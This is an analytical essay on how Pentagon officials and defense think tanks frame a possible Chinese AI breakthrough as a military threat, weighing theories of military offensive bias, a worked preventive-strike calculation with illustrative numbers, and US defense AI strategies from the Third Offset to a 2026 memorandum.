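# How the US defense establishment frames a Chinese AI breakthrough as a military threat

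## Who makes up the defense establishment and what responses it could favor

The 2018 US National Defense Strategy centered on competition with China and Russia and named artificial intelligence (AI) among the technologies needed to win future wars. Since then, commanders and defense think tanks have mostly described AI as a field of military competition with China. If China came close to a sudden gain in AI that US officials considered dangerous, the president would have to choose among responses ranging from talks to bombing. Many of the people preparing those responses would have spent years treating Chinese AI as a military problem. No such crisis has happened, so there is only indirect evidence on whether their background would push a president toward pressure and force or toward deterrence and negotiation. Judging that evidence requires knowing who these people are and what they could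 propose.

### Membership and money

The defense establishment consists of the Pentagon and the research institutes and think tanks that advise it. The Pentagon is the US Department of Defense, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025. It includes civilian leaders, uniformed commanders, and defense intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency. Among the commanders are the heads of the services and of the combatant commands, including Indo-Pacific Command, which would run a war with China. The most important advisory organizations for AI are RAND (a nonprofit that grew out of Air Force research after the Second World War), the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), and the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). White House staff, diplomats, and AI companies are outside the establishment, though people often move between these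 groups and the establishment.

RAND's money comes largely from government contracts. According to RAND's *How We're Funded*, its revenue in fiscal 2025 was $469.7 million, including $82.1 million from the Office of the Secretary of War and other national security agencies, $55.7 million from the Air Force and $47.1 million from the Army. Those three sums make up about 39 percent of the total. The buyers include Indo-Pacific Command, Strategic Command and the Office of Net Assessment, which makes long-range comparisons of military power for the Pentagon. But the Pentagon did not commission RAND's work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Operating income and philanthropic gifts pay for that work, according to RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*. One past donor, Open Philanthropy, lists gifts to RAND of $6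 million, $5 million and $2.5 million under potential risks from advanced AI, so some of RAND's backers worry about the technology itself and not only about who gets it first.

CNAS and CSIS take money from arms makers. The best counts come from the Quincy Institute, a think tank that opposes what it considers an overly militarized foreign policy. Its *Big Ideas and Big Money* estimates that defense companies gave more than $34.7 million to 50 leading US think tanks from 2019 to 2023, including $6.6 million to CNAS and $4.1 million to CSIS. These estimates are low because they use the bottom of the range wherever a think tank reports gifts only in ranges. Quincy's *Think Tank Funding Tracker Provides Insight into Cheerleading of Iran War* (2026) puts defense companies' gifts to CNAS at $1.42 million for 2024 alone. CSIS lists Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, General Dynamics and RTX among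 its largest corporate donors, along with Amazon and Qualcomm, which sell cloud computing and chips.

These figures show that there is a conflict of interest, but not that a donor ever changed a conclusion. It also isn't obvious which conclusion an arms maker would want. Arms makers sell more aircraft during a long rivalry than for a single raid on a data center, so their money gives think tanks at least as much reason to favor expensive deterrence as a strike.

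None of these people can order an attack. The Constitution makes the president commander in chief, and orders pass from the president through the secretary to the combatant commanders. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior officer, advises but commands no forces. Only Congress can declare war, but presidents have often used force without a declaration.

### Three things "breakthrough" can mean

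People use the phrase "AI breakthrough" for quite different events. The mildest is a Chinese model that matches or passes the American ones. The standard example is R1, an open-weight model (one whose files anyone can download and run) that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, recalls that hardly anyone had heard of DeepSeek before it wiped $1 trillion off US technology stocks. Yet R1 did not take the lead. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, puts it 130 days behind the first publicly available proprietary model to reach the same score. Investors were reacting to how cheaply and quickly a rival had closed in, not to a new weapon.

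A decisive military use would be, for example, software that the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, could use to break into the networks that move American fuel and troops across the Pacific, faster than defenders could fix the vulnerabilities. A lesser model with the right training might provide this even if the best general-purpose model did not. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, shows how much general ability and hacking ability can differ. It tied OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a popular ranking of text models, and a Mozilla executive told Axios, for *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026), that it was now "a U.S. versus China question." But after British and American government testers tried the model on hacking tasks, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber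 Capabilities* (2026) placed it significantly below the most recent frontier models, meaning the most capable of the day.

The third event is AGI. Here even the occurrence of the event could be in doubt. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) allows that AGI might arrive gradually and out of sight, which would leave a president acting on somebody's claim. It also argues that AGI would not turn into dominance by itself. A state would have to put it to work on particular tasks at a tolerable cost, and that could fail. The opposing view is that AGI brings a first-mover advantage, a lasting gain that goes to whoever reaches a capability first. A great deal hangs on this disagreement, because a lead that fades in a few months is a poor reason to run the risk of war. (Whether Beijing is seeking AGI at all is also in dispute.)

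### Where the two countries stand in December 2026

US firms lead Chinese firms in AI. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Raschka found that an American model, Claude Fable 5.1, had reached the same score 93 days earlier. Other measurements from 2026 give longer lags. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, put the average lag for open-weight models since January at four months. In April, the US government's AI testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) matched a Chinese model from June with an American one from the previous December, a lag of six months.

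Some of the spread in these estimates comes from the choice of tests. Developers can tune a model, on purpose or not, to questions that are already public. *How far behind are open models?* found open models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. CAISI's scores for GLM-5.2 fit this pattern. On a public set of programming problems, the model scored 75 percent against 81 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On CAISI's own private programming test, it scored 42 percent against 78 percent. The comparison is imperfect because the private test may simply be harder, but it is a reason to distrust the smallest estimates. All of these numbers also cover only models that companies have released, and laboratories in either country may have stronger ones.

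China's main constraint is access to advanced chips. Chinese companies had been renting American chips in overseas data centers, but a US rule that took effect on November 19 now requires licenses for much of that. If the Chinese company Moonshot loses all its overseas machines, it expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more, according to people who spoke to Reuters for The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). American companies have also become better at blocking distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's answers, which has helped delay the next flagship model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Over a longer period this pressure may backfire, because experts quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs* (2026) expect it to give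 Beijing one more reason to build its own advanced chips.

### Framing

How people frame a development affects which responses seem natural to them. In *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, a CSIS analysis, Williams (2026) frames Chinese open-weight models as market competition, a cheaper alternative to American products. The natural response is then a better or cheaper product, and military force would seem out of place. Those who see a race will want to speed up their own side's development or slow the other side's, and they tend to assume that once one side wins, the other cannot recover. A third framing treats AGI as a weapon, and RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* starts from the analogy with nuclear arms.

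How officials frame a threat narrows their choice of response but does not determine it. Governments responded to nuclear weapons with plans to strike rivals' facilities, but also with deterrence and arms control treaties, and an official who thinks of AGI as a bomb could favor any of these. A military framing is also not necessarily threat inflation, which means describing a danger as greater or nearer than the evidence supports. If software really could cripple American logistics, it would be accurate to describe it as a weapon.

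### Five responses to one invented case

Suppose US intelligence reports that a Chinese company has begun training a new AI model and expects it to reach AGI in six months. The president could respond in at least five ways, listed here from least to most violent.

Negotiation would mean offering Beijing something, perhaps a matching limit on American training runs, in return for pausing or allowing inspectors into the data center. The two governments could build on earlier talks, since their leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and, as CNAS notes, told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. But six months is very little time to agree on inspections.

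Deterrence would let the training run finish and try to discourage China from any hostile use of the result. One way is to threaten retaliation. The other is deterrence by denial, which means making an attack likely to fail, for example by repairing vulnerable networks and spreading aircraft over more bases. Deterrence does not stop China from having AGI, so it appeals mainly to people who think the United States could live with that.

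Economic denial means withholding the goods and services that the work depends on. If the company is renting American chips abroad, Washington might interrupt the training run within days. If the chips are already in China, a ban on new sales would mostly hurt the next run.

Sabotage means secretly damaging a Chinese AI project, for example with malware that corrupts training or an attack on the data center's power supply. It could delay the project by weeks or months, and Washington could deny responsibility, but China could do the same to American laboratories. The RAND game theory paper models this situation as a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side does better by acting against the other, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had acted. In the paper's one-round version, mutual cooperation yields the most economic growth, but mutual sabotage is the equilibrium.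 That result depends on the payoffs the author assigned and on the game having only one round. When players expect to meet again, fear of retaliation can sustain cooperation, and the paper's later versions add repeated play.

A preventive attack uses force now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, when no attack by the rival is expected soon. Here it might be a missile strike on the data center. The strike would kill people on the territory of a nuclear power, and it might only delay China's progress if copies of the model or its training data existed elsewhere. A preemptive attack responds to a belief that the rival is about to attack. Nothing in the invented case suggests that China is about to do so, so the strike would become preemptive only if new intelligence showed, for example, that the PLA meant to use the finished system against US forces within days. Officials would have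 a motive to describe a preventive strike as preemptive, since international law is far more tolerant of force against an imminent attack.

Coercion is the use of threats or limited harm, including economic harm, to change what a rival does. Economic denial and sabotage both count as coercion when they are meant to make Beijing change course, as would an ultimatum. A president could also combine responses, for instance by holding talks with Beijing while cutting off its access to chips.

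### Four steps from framing to decision

For a habit of thought in the defense establishment to end in a presidential order, it has to pass through four steps:

1. Diagnosis of the threat. Officials decide what the training run is a case of, whether the six-month estimate is believable, and whether a Chinese lead would last.
2. The list of options. Staffs turn the diagnosis into actions that real units and agencies could carry out. In a hurry, a president can hardly choose something that nobody has prepared.
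3. The advice. The secretary, the chairman and other advisers recommend one course over the rest.
4. The president's choice, which may follow the advice, split the difference or ignore it.

Identifying a threat, planning a response, recommending it and ordering it are separate steps, and evidence of one does not establish the next. A strategy document that describes AI as a race is evidence of how defense officials see the problem, but weak evidence that anyone has planned a strike. A strike plan would show that the option exists, but armed forces plan for many things that no one recommends. The president can also reject a recommendation, even a unanimous one.

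*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a RAND crisis exercise in which participants played officials responding to an invented Chinese program to reach AGI within 12 months. Participants who believed in a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, while those who worried more about the safety of the technology leaned toward an understanding with China, even if it meant giving up some of the American lead. It is unclear whether these beliefs shaped the participants' policy preferences or the reverse, since someone who already favors toughness toward China may find the first-mover argument easier to believe. The exercise ended with a recommendation to the president, before anyone had to decide whether to follow it.

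## Theories of why military organizations might favor striking first

Political scientists have long suspected that the organization a person works for partly shapes beliefs like those that divided the players in RAND's exercise. In 1984 Barry Posen, Jack Snyder and Stephen Van Evera each argued that armed forces tend to prefer offensive doctrines (a doctrine is the set of principles by which a force expects to fight). Ten years later Scott Sagan added that officers are more open than civilians to preventive war. These claims are separate, because an army can plan to win by attacking without wanting to start a war. None of this work was about AI, so applying it to a Chinese breakthrough takes some care.

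### Where the argument came from

The original puzzle was why Europe's armies planned to attack in 1914, when machine guns, barbed wire and accurate rifles had made it ruinous to attack entrenched troops. Van Evera (1984), in *Cult of the Offensive*, points out that Europeans had largely overlooked the lessons of four wars, from the American Civil War to the Russo-Japanese War, that had shown the new strength of defenders. Snyder, in *Ideology of the Offensive*, studied French, German and Russian planning and blamed organizational biases, which encouraged offensive postures even when the motive was self-defense. Posen, in *The Sources of Military Doctrine*, studied France, Britain and Germany between the world wars to compare organization theory with balance of power theory, which explains doctrine by the threats a state faces.

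In *More Will Be Worse*, a revised version of the 1994 article, Sagan argues that military officers influence what a state does and have their own reasons to favor attacking early. He was replying to Kenneth Waltz, who held that the spread of nuclear weapons would make war rarer because any rational leader would fear retaliation. Sagan treats the United States as a hard test of his own argument because its officers are professionals under firm civilian control. His main evidence is that senior officers urged Truman and Eisenhower to start a preventive war, which both presidents refused to do.

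### Five mechanisms

Military organizations may prefer the offensive because it reduces uncertainty. An attacker chooses the time and place and can follow a rehearsed plan, while the defender has to improvise. Uncertainty matters more to armed forces than to most organizations because they can lose so much so fast. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Military Organizations, the Business of War, and what it means for Innovation*, a set of course notes, gives the examples of Egypt, which lost its air force to Israel in a day in 1967, and Japan, which lost four aircraft carriers in a day at Midway. This risk makes striking first tempting even for a country that is content with the status quo. But the notes also describe a tendency toward caution, because an officer's mistake can get comrades killed or even lose the war.

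A preference for the offensive can also distort how officers read new technology. Van Evera (2001), in *Militarism*, gives the example of the French general Ferdinand Foch, who wrongly concluded that better firearms help the attacker. Foch calculated that if 2,000 attackers face 1,000 defenders and everyone fires once a minute, the attackers have an advantage of 1,000 bullets a minute. With rifles that fire ten times a minute, the advantage grows to 10,000. The arithmetic is correct, but under that much fire both sides have to take cover, which stops the attackers from advancing.

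The second mechanism is self-interest. Offense gives officers more freedom. Politicians have a reason to supervise a defensive war because it tends to end in a bargain, but they can stand back from a war for outright victory until it is over. An offensive strategy also usually requires the government to buy larger forces than a defensive one. Officers care strongly about the size of their service because, unlike doctors or lawyers, they have only one possible employer. Van Evera cites a 1971 finding that the US military had asked for 25 to 35 percent more than the president and Congress thought adequate in every year since the Second World War. In 1934 a Japanese admiral said that even war with the United States was acceptable "if it will get us a budget." Most of this evidence shows only that services want money, though, and they can also get it during a long peace if military spending stays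 high.

Planners also tend to assume the worst case, because their job is to find threats and because they judge other countries partly by their war plans, which are often more aggressive than the foreign policies behind them. Military briefers told the incoming Kennedy administration that Soviet ground forces in Europe had a superiority of more than 7 to 1 over NATO's, but a careful review then found the two sides about equal on the ground. However, Van Evera argues that armed forces exaggerate threats that justify more of what they already have, and play down threats that would force them to change or make them look bad. British admirals who favored battleships in the 1930s ignored the threat from German submarines. In Vietnam, where a low count suggested progress, US military intelligence estimated enemy strength at 270,000, while the CIA estimated 600,000.

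Officers know about this bias, and some warn against it. An article published by the Pentagon's National Defense University (NDU Press, 2016) calls it a "quiet success" when a country avoids exaggerating a threat, and says that nobody celebrates the wars this prevents.

A fourth mechanism is the belief that war will come sooner or later. Before 1914, lecturers at the Russian staff academy taught that war with Germany and Austria-Hungary was unavoidable. Between the world wars, Japanese and American naval officers widely assumed that their countries would fight each other. Both predicted wars happened, but that doesn't show the officers had judged well. Van Evera argues that the European generals helped cause the war they expected by basing their advice on that expectation. A forecast without a date is also very hard to refute. In 1871, when relations with Russia were good, the Prussian chief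 of staff Helmuth von Moltke predicted war with it. The war came 43 years later, so acting on the prediction at once would have meant giving up four decades of peace.

The last mechanism is training, which teaches officers to define victory as defeating the enemy's forces. Sagan argues that they therefore give less weight than civilians do to the diplomatic, moral and domestic drawbacks of a preventive war. Officers also give little attention to the aftermath, partly because military organizations plan one step at a time and partly because running the postwar world is the politicians' job.

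### The preventive calculation

Attacking now looks better than waiting when the expected result of war now, minus the attacker's losses from fighting, exceeds the expected result of waiting. For example, a Chinese company might be six months from AGI. On a scale of results from 0 to 100, 0 means the United States loses everything at stake in the rivalry and 100 means China does not get AGI first. All the numbers that follow are invented.

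Suppose China has a 60 percent chance of getting AGI first if Washington waits, and a 20 percent chance if Washington bombs the data center. Suppose also that the attack carries an expected loss of 30 points. The fighting, the damage to trade and the anger of allies account for 15 points, and a 1 percent chance of a nuclear war, counted as a loss of 1,500 points, accounts for the other 15.

If a Chinese lead would fade within months, coming second might still be worth 80 points. Waiting is then clearly the better choice, at 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 80 = 88 points. Attacking is worth 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 80 = 96 points, minus the 30 lost by attacking, which leaves 66.

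If whoever gets AGI first keeps the advantage forever, coming second is worth nothing, and the value of waiting falls to 40. Attacking is worth 80 − 30 = 50, so it now looks better. Only the belief about how long a lead lasts has changed, while the data center, the missiles and the risk of nuclear war are the same as before.

In general, the attack looks better when

(drop in the chance that China is first) × (loss from coming second) > cost of the attack.

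In this example the drop is 40 percentage points and the cost is 30, so the loss from coming second has to exceed 75 points. Changing other beliefs gives other answers:

| What the adviser believes | Value of waiting | Value of attacking |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese lead would fade | 88 | 66 |
| A Chinese lead would be permanent | 40 | 50 |
| Permanent lead, but bombing only cuts China's chance to 40 percent, because copies exist elsewhere | 40 | 30 |
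| Permanent lead, and a 3 percent chance of nuclear war | 40 | 20 |
| A Chinese lead would fade, but an equally costly war is coming anyway unless the US attacks now | 58 | 66 |

To justify an attack, an adviser who believes in a large first-mover advantage must also think that bombing would work and that the risk of nuclear war is small. Belief in that advantage isn't strictly necessary, because someone who is sure that war is coming doesn't expect to avoid it by waiting, and may prefer to attack even when little depends on who gets AGI first.

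Military training affects how officers count the harm from attacking. If 10 of the 30 points of harm are diplomatic and domestic, an officer who leaves them out will favor attacking once the loss from coming second exceeds 50 points instead of 75. An officer who overrates offensive action will overestimate how much bombing reduces China's chances, and a worst-case planner will start with too high an estimate of the chance that China gets there first.

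A president would also have options besides waiting and bombing, such as sabotage. Suppose sabotage cuts China's chance from 60 to 40 percent and does 5 points of harm, including any from Chinese retaliation. Under a permanent lead, sabotage is worth 60 − 5 = 55, more than either waiting or bombing. Someone who accepts the entire first-mover argument can therefore still oppose a preventive attack, and evidence that officials believe in first-mover advantage is better evidence that they would favor some form of coercion than that they would favor bombing.

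### What the theories predict about AI

Each mechanism implies something that strategy documents, crisis exercises or recorded advice could show to be right or wrong.

| Mechanism | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Offense reduces uncertainty | Doctrine stresses using AI to strike faster or first, and treats tools that find software flaws as weapons while neglecting their use in repair | Plans put at least as much into repairing networks and dispersing forces, and teams in exercises choose these when short of time |
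| Budgets and autonomy | Each service cites Chinese AI as a reason to buy more of what it already wants, and commanders ask for freedom to act without approval | Services give up favored weapons because of Chinese AI, or ask for closer civilian supervision |
| Worst-case planning | Official estimates of Chinese AI turn out too high more often than too low | Errors fall evenly on both sides, or officials mostly underestimate China |
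| War is coming | Texts treat war with China as a question of when, and treat each year of waiting as a loss | Texts describe war as avoidable and say what the United States could gain by waiting |
| Military over diplomatic costs | Advice on strikes covers targets and weapons in detail but says little about allies or the aftermath | Officers raise these costs themselves and advise against attacking because of them |

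Sagan's theory also predicts that, given the same briefing, officers will be more willing than civilians to attack a Chinese AI project that poses no immediate threat. This prediction would be the most useful to test, because most of the other evidence can be explained without bias. A Pentagon strategy will discuss military uses of AI whether or not its writers are biased, just as a health ministry's would discuss medical uses. A single year's estimate can also be too high by chance, so testing for worst-case planning requires estimates from several years.

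A preference for attack is not always a bias. Carter, a major writing on airpower, concludes that defenders in the air have no advantage of position or time, which would make an offensive air doctrine reasonable. Carter reserves the phrase "cult of the offensive" for a belief so strong that an organization no longer evaluates its doctrine objectively. By that standard, a document that favors attacking with AI is weak evidence of such a cult. The evidence would be stronger if officers kept planning to attack after seeing good evidence that defense worked better.

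### Culture and domestic politics

In *Imagining War* (first published in 1997), Kier (2017) rejects the idea that armed forces inherently prefer the offensive. Kier argues that civilians set limits, often for domestic reasons, and that an army's culture determines what its officers think they can do within those limits. Between the wars, French politicians cut conscription to one year. Officers believed that men with so little training could hold a line but not attack, so they planned to defend. An army with different beliefs about its conscripts might have planned differently.

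*Military "Culture" and the Fall of France in 1940* disputes Kier's further claim that French and British doctrine caused the defeat of 1940, and blames poor execution instead. This does not challenge Kier's explanation of where the doctrine came from. Van Evera could reply that the French case is an exception to a pattern found in many countries, and *Militarism* accepts that armed forces may adopt defensive strategies when civilians demand them. Kier's and Van Evera's views are compatible if the preference for offense is a tendency that culture and civilian orders can override.

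Kier's argument implies that the services need not react alike to Chinese AI. The Air Force and the Army could propose quite different responses to the same Chinese model, and orders from civilian leaders could push either service toward defense. Kier's argument would gain support if Pentagon documents differed more between services, or between administrations, than the organizational theories predict.

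### The record of American officers

Betts, in *Soldiers, Statesmen, and Cold War Crises*, examines twenty American decisions about intervening abroad and ten about escalating, including those over Korea, Berlin, Cuba and Vietnam. Relying on Betts, Van Evera concludes that US officers were no more hawkish than US civilians and that, if anything, their advice has become more dovish relative to that of civilians since 1972. The debate before the invasion of Iraq fits this pattern. Feaver and Gelpi (2011) write in *Choosing your battles* that top officers appeared reluctant and that the most hawkish voices in government were civilians who had never served.

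Sagan argues that Betts's finding may hold for military interventions in general but not for preventive war. A small war in a distant country offers officers little except risk, while a preventive war offers a chance to remove a growing danger while they can still win, on a plan of their own choosing. The distinction is reasonable, but the evidence for it is much thinner than for Betts's finding. It comes from a few episodes, mostly early in the nuclear age, and Sagan acknowledges that some prominent civilians also called for preventive war. An attack on a Chinese data center would be preventive, so it fits Sagan's argument, but it would also mean fighting a nuclear power, which gives officers plenty of reason for caution.

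Officers who are slow to recommend force may still want to use a lot of it if they do fight. The survey evidence in *Choosing Your Battles* shows that civilian elites without military service are more willing to use force in small steps, while elite officers favor using it decisively. If a president asked for a missile strike on one building in China, the Joint Chiefs might well object, but they might also propose a much larger plan that began with China's air defenses.

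Civilian oversight may also explain American officers' caution. Sechser (2004), in *Are Soldiers Less War-Prone than Statesmen?*, found in a statistical comparison that countries under military government were significantly more likely to start armed conflicts than those under civilian control. The finding doesn't settle what officers would do in Washington, where civilian control is strong. *How Civilian Control May Breed the Use of Force*, however, argues that civilian control can make force seem more legitimate if the civilian political culture is already militaristic and an outside event sets it off. In a crisis over AI, much would therefore depend on what the civilians believed.

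### Civilians who write about AI

Many of the people who write about AI for the Pentagon are civilians, including most analysts at RAND, CNAS and CSIS. They didn't choose a military career and generals don't promote them, so theories about officers may not apply to them.

Van Evera argues that armed forces make war more likely mainly through what they persuade other people to believe. He denies that officers have an innate taste for war, but says they exaggerate threats and the usefulness of force to win budgets and independence, and civilians then act on what they have heard. He describes officers helping friendly civilian strategists and creating "quasi-civilian" think tanks to spread military views. If he is right, civilian authorship does not keep military views out of a document, and officers and civilians might well give the same advice in a crisis because they had absorbed the same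 ideas, whereas Sagan's theory predicts a gap between the two groups.

Agreement would then prove very little. Officers and civilians might agree because the Pentagon shaped what the civilians think, or because both had looked at the same facts and reached a sensible conclusion. Civilian analysts have also corrected military thinking. Sagan recounts that in the 1950s, RAND researchers showed that the Air Force was basing its bombers where a surprise attack could destroy them, and went over the heads of resisting officers to get this changed.

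The channels of influence Van Evera describes should also be weaker for AI than they were for bombers or missiles. Armed forces shape opinion largely by controlling information, and Van Evera says they control less of it in the United States, where there are many civilian experts. Outside researchers can test China's open-weight models. The leading American laboratories are private companies, and an AI researcher who leaves the Pentagon has other employers to choose from. However, outsiders could not check secret intelligence about an unreleased Chinese model, and a president told that China was six months from AGI would probably be relying on such intelligence.

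## What Pentagon strategies say, from the Third Offset to 2026

Some of the habits that these theories predict should show up in the strategies the Pentagon publishes every few years. The law requires the secretary of defense to set out the department's priorities, and since 2018 secretaries have done so in a National Defense Strategy. The Pentagon also issued AI strategies in 2018, 2023 and 2026. The Third Offset, an effort that began in 2014, preceded all of these and brought AI into the Pentagon's planning for China. The points that matter for a future crisis are whom officials saw as the rival, what they expected AI to do, and what response they thought should follow.

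### The Third Offset

In November 2014, Secretary of Defense Chuck Hagel announced a plan that became known as the Third Offset. An offset strategy counters a rival's advantage with a different kind of strength instead of trying to match it. The plan came mainly from Hagel's deputy, Robert Work, who stayed on under the next two secretaries until 2017.

*Beyond the Third Offset* (Hasik, 2018) describes the two earlier offsets. In the 1950s, the Soviet Union had larger conventional forces in Europe than NATO, and the Eisenhower administration threatened to answer an invasion with nuclear weapons, which cost far less than matching those forces. In 1977, with Soviet forces still larger, Secretary of Defense Harold Brown turned to precision weapons and electronic warfare, where Pentagon leaders expected a lasting American lead. Work hoped that AI would provide a similar advantage over China and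 Russia. *A History of the Third Offset, 2014–2018* (Gentile, Shurkin et al., 2021) points out that the Soviet bloc never invaded, so nobody knows whether either earlier offset would have worked. It adds that Work's team understood how useful this history was for promoting the new plan inside the Pentagon.

In *An Interview with Robert O. Work* (Eliason, 2017), Work explained what the United States needed to offset. American forces would have to cross an ocean to reach a war near China, while Chinese forces would already be there. China and Russia had also nearly caught up in what Work called battle networks: sensors that find targets, computers and communications that make sense of the data, weapons that strike, and supplies that keep everything running. Both countries had spent heavily on ways to disable the American network, such as cyberattacks and anti-satellite weapons.

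The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon on technology, recommended putting AI and autonomous systems into the American network. Work divided this into five components, which he described in a speech in October 2016 that C4ISRNET reported:

1. Learning machines, which sort through more data than people can. Work gave the example of software that used social media posts to trace the Russian missile launcher behind the destruction of a passenger jet over Ukraine in 2014.
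2. Human-machine collaboration, in which computers combine and display information so that a commander can make better decisions.
3. Assisted human operations, such as wearable electronics and exoskeletons for soldiers.
4. Combat teaming, in which crewed vehicles fight alongside uncrewed ones.
5. Weapons that share data over a network, including autonomous weapons, very fast missiles and tools for cyber and electronic attack.

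All five would help the United States fight a war. None would slow down China's own work on AI.

At first, the money went mostly to testing. Work told a CNAS conference to expect $12 billion to $15 billion in the 2017 budget for wargames, experiments and demonstrations, according to Breaking Defense. Substantial funding would come later, and only for technologies that proved effective.

Work said the aim was conventional deterrence, or discouraging a non-nuclear attack, and that this would also help prevent a nuclear confrontation. In the 2016 speech he called China and Russia "pacing competitors" and said they were not adversaries. He made the same distinction to Eliason but later in that answer referred to "our big state adversaries." The mild wording may partly reflect official policy, which still treated both countries as potential partners. Gentile and colleagues report that Work wanted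 the United States to treat both countries as competitors and, in a crisis, even as enemies. They describe this idea as somewhat heretical in the Pentagon at the time.

Work did not expect an American lead in AI to last. He said the Pentagon knew in the 1970s that the Soviets couldn't follow, but now commercial companies were driving the technology and software crossed borders easily. He was content to have "fast followers" as long as the United States was a "fast leader." His expectation that the lead would not last weakens the case for a preventive attack.

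Hasik doubts that AI was the right choice for an offset. If precise autonomous weapons became available to everyone, they might hurt the United States more than China, because US forces fighting overseas depend on crowded ports, large air bases and a few aircraft carriers. Hasik also warns that autonomous systems could let the side that moves first do more damage before the other reacts, making a preemptive attack more likely to succeed. In a crisis, each government would then have more reason to fear waiting, even if both had bought the systems to deter a war.

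### The two strategies of 2018

The Department of Defense's *Summary of the 2018 National Defense Strategy* (2018), issued under Secretary Jim Mattis, replaced terrorism with competition between states as the main concern of US national security. It called China and Russia revisionist powers, meaning countries that want to change the international order in their favor. It said China was seeking dominance in the Indo-Pacific first and global preeminence later. Gentile and colleagues treat the document as proof of the Third Offset's influence, though they allow that Work's effort may not have been the direct cause. China's military buildup could have led the Pentagon to the same view.

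AI had a small part in the 2018 strategy. It was one of eight technologies on a list that included advanced computing and biotechnology, and it came up again in a short paragraph promising to invest in autonomous systems. The planned response to China was a more lethal military, stronger alliances and cheaper ways of doing business. The Pentagon wanted weapons that could hit targets inside an enemy's air defenses, which fits the theory that armed forces prefer the offensive. But it also wanted to move its forces from large, exposed bases to smaller, more scattered ones, a defensive measure. The strategy's "most far-reaching objective" was a military relationship with China based on transparency and non-aggression.

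In a separate AI strategy prepared the same year, the Department of Defense came closer to describing Chinese AI as a danger in itself. It warned that Chinese and Russian investments in military AI "threaten to erode" American advantages and could destabilize the international order. This warning treats a rival's investment as a threat before the rival has used the result, which is the first half of an argument for prevention. But the department did not propose stopping the investment. It planned to adopt AI itself, starting with routine jobs such as analyzing images, predicting when aircraft parts would fail and reducing repetitive office work.

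Parts of the Pentagon's 2018 AI strategy could support a case for negotiation. The Pentagon promised to fund research into AI that is less prone to accidents, including those caused by two systems interacting. It also wanted an open international research agenda to reduce the chance of misperception and miscalculation. It called for strong channels for talks between armed forces, but did not say whether China would take part.

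### Pacing and speed, 2022 and 2023

The Defense Department's 2022 National Defense Strategy called China the "pacing challenge" and Russia, which had invaded Ukraine that February, an "acute threat." According to Defense Daily, Secretary Lloyd Austin explained that Russia posed an immediate danger but, unlike China, could not challenge the whole American position over the long term.

A pacing challenge is a standard for planning. US forces should be good enough to defeat China's, whatever China intends to do, so the term isn't a forecast of war. But the standard rises with every Chinese improvement, which gives each service a constant reason to ask for more. The response was again deterrence, which appears in two of the four priorities in the Department of Defense's *NDS Fact Sheet*. Austin also expected a long rivalry. In a passage that Erickson (2022) reproduces in *Key China Content!*,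 he called China the most consequential competitor "for the coming decades." A competition that long leaves time to recover from a setback, which makes a strike to prevent a single setback harder to justify.

On AI, the 2022 strategy planned for the Pentagon to follow quickly behind commercial companies, which were developing the technology anyway. The Department of Defense's *Data, Analytics, and Artificial Intelligence Adoption Strategy* (2023) set out the details. Its central idea was to gain "decision advantage" by giving officers and officials better information so that they could make better decisions faster. The Pentagon hoped this would improve battlefield awareness, planning, supply, office work and "kill chains," the steps from finding a target to hitting it. The document presented China as the main competitor to deter, and as one that had announced that it intended to use AI for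 military advantage.

Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks, who presented the strategy in November 2023, said that the United States was not seeking an AI arms race with China (Wang, *Pentagon unveils AI strategy to boost US 'decision advantage' in China competition*). She also said that "unsafe systems are ineffective systems" (Department of Defense, *DOD Releases AI Adoption Strategy*). On this view, the military need not choose between safety and usefulness, because safety is part of what makes a weapon useful. Still, the 2023 strategy already stressed speed. It called for measuring deployment speed in hours or days, and for managing risks by deploying systems and learning from them rather than trying to forecast everything that could go wrong.

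In August 2023, Hicks had also announced Replicator, a program to field thousands of "attritable" drones, cheap enough to lose, in the air, on land and at sea within 18 to 24 months. She said openly that the purpose was to overcome China's advantage in mass, its larger numbers of ships, missiles and people. The program fits deterrence by denial because swarms of drones could help sink an invasion fleet in a war over Taiwan. It came from a civilian and went against the services' usual preference for small numbers of expensive ships and aircraft. Replicator was the Pentagon's most direct use of autonomous technology against China, but it was still a plan to buy equipment for a war that China might start.

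### Hegseth's AI memorandum

Pete Hegseth, who became secretary in January 2025, dropped Hicks's caution about arms races. In the AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), a six-page memorandum that Hegseth signed on January 9, 2026, he writes of "the AI arms race," states that "speed wins" and tells officials to judge tradeoffs "as if we were at war." Read quickly, this sounds like a secretary preparing to confront China over AI. But each phrase introduces an order about how the Pentagon runs itself:

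- "AI arms race" opens a paragraph on software design. Hegseth wants systems made of interchangeable parts, so that the Pentagon can replace a component as fast as companies improve it.
- "Speed wins" leads to an order to measure how quickly each project puts AI into use.
- "As if we were at war" refers to rules on data sharing, security approval, testing, contracts and hiring. A new board will meet every month and can waive any requirement that isn't in law.

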